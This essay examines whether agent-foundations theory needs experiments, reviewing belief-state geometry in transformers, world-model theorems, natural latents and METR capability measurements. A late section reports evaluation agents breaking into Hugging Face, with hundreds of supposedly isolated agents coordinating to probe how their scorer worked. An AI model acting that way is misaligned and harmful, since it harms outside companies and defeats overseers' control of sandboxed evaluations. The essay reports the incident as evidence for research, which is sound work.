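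Altair says that scientists usually have to look for the underlying laws, but with AI we already know them, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which systems learn. We want to know what will result from these laws, for instance how many advanced systems will seek power as a means to their other goals. So he thinks we need to understand the information we already have, not gather more. Chemists needed experiments because everyday observations fit many theories of matter, but Altair believes he has learned enough about agents from decades of living among them and from long discussions with colleagues.

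Altair compares agent foundations to computability theory. Archimedes could not have worked out that theory, because he had no experience of computing machines. Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have done so if they had needed to, without knowing anything about transistors. He accepts that researchers in other parts of AI safety can usefully experiment on existing models, because they study different questions, such as how those models are dangerous.

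The step about known laws is the weakest. Physicists knew the equations of fluid motion long before 1975, but Gollub and Swinney still needed an experiment to find out that Landau was wrong about the flow they studied. Altair says that our current knowledge contains the answers to his questions, just as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true. Even if he is right, we may find some of those answers sooner by experiment than by proof.

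### Objections and replies

The anonymous critic who commented on *Agent foundations* argues that the field is not unusual in studying something that does not exist yet, since scientists also search for room-temperature superconductors, which nobody has made. The critic adds that researchers can already test theories of agency on humans and current AI models, and that the models are cheap to run and easy to question. The critic sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about future machines if it explains nothing about humans or current models.

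If Altair's theory applies only above some level of intelligence, as he could answer, it might not apply to the first dangerous systems either. The critic quotes Soares's expectation that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no clearly separate goal. The critic also thinks researchers lack important information about how far people and AI models behave like agents and in what respects they do not.

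Altair replied that he had not meant "experiments" to cover all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, and he intends to work out applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. He did not have one after more than three years, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which deals with energies that no experiment can reach. Altair answered that he wants a theory that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems".

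This reply reduces much of the disagreement to one about timing, but it is hard to reconcile with Altair's essay. A theory of the phenomenon cannot make testable predictions about current models unless they display at least some of it, and if they do, experiments on them might help him choose his definitions now.

Mateusz Bagiński accepted that the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation. He thought it might equally turn out like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate others. His example is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's metabolic rate increases roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. Biologists found the pattern in measurements, and Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry supplies around the body. Bagiński's reply is the most useful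 in the discussion because he treats the critic's suspicion that computation is unusually easy to formalise as an open question that evidence could answer.

Cole Wyeth gave the example of his own prediction that language models would forecast sequences that short programs can produce reasonably well without extra training. He reported that they apparently do. An ideal learner in the standard theory expects such sequences, but Wyeth called the connection very loose. People with no theory of ideal learning might have expected the same of any good general predictor.

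An experiment may show that a definition in a theory of this type gives the wrong answer about familiar cases, or that real systems do not satisfy a theorem's assumptions. Or it may show only that somebody can build something useful with the theory, which could be true even if the theory were wrong.

### A pattern inside a small transformer

The clearest case of theory leading to an experiment comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It describes what an ideal observer has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

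Suppose a source repeatedly outputs a 0, a 1, and then a random choice of 0 or 1. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees 10 instead cannot tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both observers should consider 0 and 1 equally likely next. But if the next digit is 0, the first observer should then expect another 0, while the second should expect a 1. An observer who remembered only the odds on the next digit could not tell these two situations apart. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the source's hidden states, which here are its three positions in the cycle.

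Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A belief about which of three hidden states a source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For one such source, called Mess3, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the source's next symbol and recorded 64 numbers describing its internal activity after each input. Using linear regression, they found a plane in this 64-dimensional space on which the activity formed the predicted fractal.

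A flexible enough method can find almost any shape in so many dimensions, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the plane to a fifth of the data, the fractal also appeared in the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

A second source produces two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (a perfect match would be 1). For distances between next-digit odds, the R² was 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

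This experiment tested whether trained networks come close enough to ideal prediction for the theorem about ideal prediction to apply to them. It did not test the theorem itself, which has a proof. The experiment also showed that training produces the simple linear layout of belief states, which the theorem does not imply. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, built by hand to predict the second source perfectly, whose belief states did not have this layout. Someone therefore had to examine trained networks to learn that training produces it. This counts against Altair's argument, since everyone involved knew the laws by which the network learned.

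The prediction was also looser than the fractal suggests. For the second source, the pattern appeared only in all the network's layers together, not in the final layer or any other single layer. The theory allows this because, before producing its output, the network can discard distinctions that do not affect the next digit. But a prediction is easier to satisfy when it allows the pattern to appear in more places. The sources had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not show how the network updates its beliefs. They also did not test any definition of an agent, since a network that predicts symbols does not choose actions in pursuit of goals.

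### From toy sources to language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in six openly available language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. The study gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters, each from one of 40 unfamiliar sources, and tested whether they inferred the source as they processed the text. At the best layer for each combination of model and source, the R² between the model's activity and the correct belief states was between 0.83 and 0.99.

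They also tested the effect of changing the activity. When they replaced the part that encoded one belief with the part that would encode another, the model's predictions moved toward those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is better evidence than a matching pattern alone because it suggests that the model uses the pattern. But the intervention may have worked only by changing the model's odds for the next letter, which are part of any belief state.

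Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and for some settings of these sources they found no sign of more than very short-term memory. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent replication. It does remove the doubt that the first paper's pattern appears only in networks trained solely on a toy source.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. One language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a hidden influence nudged its choice of words. The influence had eight settings arranged in a ring. At each word or word fragment, it had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to a neighbouring setting. Jerpelea then trained a new model on this text. The new model's activity matched the beliefs of an ideal observer with an R² of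 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the influence could jump to any other setting, reached 0.41 on the same documents.

The gap of 0.08 between the two models is more informative than the 0.49, because both models had learned to recognise the eight settings but only one could have learned the ring. As the theory predicts, the gap disappeared in the part of each document before the influence first moved, where having learned the ring does not help. The eight settings were also weakly arranged in a ring inside the model, and of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted best.

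In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups that might represent beliefs, using text in which nobody had planted a hidden variable. The search produced 13 candidates. In five of them, the group's combined state predicted the next word better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. Of three randomly assembled groups, none passed either test. But when Levinson used the groups to steer the model's writing, the random ones scored about as well as most of the candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

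In these studies, the test gets weaker as the system becomes more realistic. Researchers can calculate the fractal for Mess3 before training the network, but they don't know the hidden states behind English, so they couldn't have used the theory to predict which pattern Levinson should find.

### Theorems about world models

A different line of work concerns agents that do choose actions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, concludes that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved the theorem behind the example of the robot and the lever, in which the robot's choices between goals reveal how often a light comes on. For a result that really has probability P, the error in the estimate is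 at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and the failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success can fall below the best possible. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.007 when n is 10,001. But an agent that pursues only immediate results can do its task perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

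Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much training it had, so its worst-case failure rate was 1. At that rate, the formula puts no limit on the error. Yet the estimates were accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

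This tested the theorem's assumptions. The agents violated one of them and the conclusion still held approximately, so that assumption was probably stronger than necessary. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved a version that requires only good average performance and allows agents to choose partly at random. He also proved that agents that cannot see the complete state of their environment must remember the distinctions they need to do well on the tested goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reports similar extensions, with less accurate estimates for agents that choose at random.

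A world with 20 states is very small, and the method would be difficult to use on a much larger one. According to Nayebi, the number of goals it needs grows in proportion to n, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With five actions and an n of 50, that is on the order of 100,000 goals for 20 states and 250 million for 1,000 states. Anyone who wanted to check the theorem on an agent that browses the web would first have to decide what counts as a state, and would then need a method that uses fewer goals.

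The experiment did not test the definition of a world model either. Richens and colleagues say that an agent has a world model if somebody can calculate the environment's probabilities, within some error, from the agent's choices. They acknowledge that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A machine that looked up every choice in an enormous table would qualify. They wanted to settle a dispute over the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal picture of the world. But a critic who uses "model" to mean something the agent consults can accept the theorem and still agree with Brooks. In October 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* still found the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", with people applying it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

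Altair has worked on this question himself. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) asked how much we learn about an environment from being told which rule of behaviour is best for a single goal. With N states and m actions, there are m^N rules that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one rule is best into one where another is best. So if we initially consider all environments equally likely, each rule is best in an equal share of them, and learning the best rule gives us N log₂ m bits.

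For the environment with 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of that environment requires 1,900 probabilities, so an agent that is perfect at one task need contain very little information about its world. The result makes the theorem about general agents easier to interpret, because it shows how much that theorem depends on the wide range of goals. Harwood and colleagues hope that such results will help people judge when to trust a machine learning system. To use them that way, somebody would have to check by observation whether the system is close to optimal and whether its environment is anything like a random one.

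Other researchers have used these ideas to build systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem of Richens and his colleagues as proof that general agents need world models, then presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including web pages and phone screens. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained to predict what happens next in text-based environments can help agents learn if the training covers enough kinds of behaviour. Projects like these test an application at most, and the researchers could have done almost the same work without the theorem. They trained models directly for prediction, whereas the theorem concerns world models that agents acquire whether or not anyone intends it.

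### Natural latents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects different minds studying the same world to arrive at many of the same concepts. If he is right, people may be able to find human concepts inside an AI system. He and David Lorell have tried to define these shared concepts exactly, as "natural latents".

Two batches of a thousand tosses of the same bent coin are related, because if one contains many heads, the other probably does too. The coin's bias accounts for this relation completely, since someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias. A natural latent is a quantity that meets both conditions, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell proved, roughly, that if two observers make the same predictions, one observer's natural latent can be worked out from whatever the other uses to account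 for the relation.

Researchers could test the definition by looking for quantities inside trained networks that meet both conditions, and checking whether they correspond to concepts that people use. They could test the theorem's assumptions by checking whether two networks make similar enough predictions for it to apply. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that vision and language models represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. This fits Wentworth's expectation, but it tests neither the definition nor the theorem's assumptions, and the models may be alike partly because they learned from similar data. Nayebi's result is also a theorem rather than a measurement. It shows that, under certain conditions, agents with almost perfect performance must draw the same distinctions where these matter for their decisions.

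The critic of *Agent foundations* judges this work harshly, saying that Wentworth's one acknowledged attempt to turn the theory into a useful product failed. Two years earlier, Wentworth had written that theory advancing faster than practice is a potential red flag. The product's failure is evidence about an application, but it does not test the theory's definition. Altair's reason for avoiding experiments does not apply here, however, because the theory is about how minds form concepts, and both people and existing neural networks already do that.

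### Do existing systems display the phenomenon?

Altair's claim that current models do not display what he studies was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in the same month as Altair's essay. A later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest time METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

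There is also evidence of coordination. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

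These agents were part of the world they acted on, had to deal with copies of themselves, and took many steps toward what investigators could describe as a goal. Those features are much of what MIRI meant by embedded agency. With an exact definition of an agent, researchers should be able to tell whether the 700 were one agent, 700 agents or something in between. They could apply rival definitions to the same records and check whether the results agree with one another and with a careful human reading.

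A good definition should also help with prediction. If similar agents in a sealed simulation are told how the scoring works, they should stop attacking if the group's aim was to understand the scorer, and carry on if it was to get the answers. METR could form its view of the aim without a theory of agency, so a theory would have to do better than an experienced investigator to show that it adds anything.

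None of this shows that the existing theorems describe these systems. A model with a time horizon of 16 hours fails about half of the tasks of that length, and it may not meet the conditions of the world-model theorems or be a single agent in Altair's sense. The break-in also supports his warning about danger, because the evaluation harmed an outside company. But researchers can learn from records of past incidents and from weaker models without creating anything more powerful.

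Altair could still reply that these systems lack the property he has in mind. He would then have to define that property precisely enough for others to look for it in the next model.
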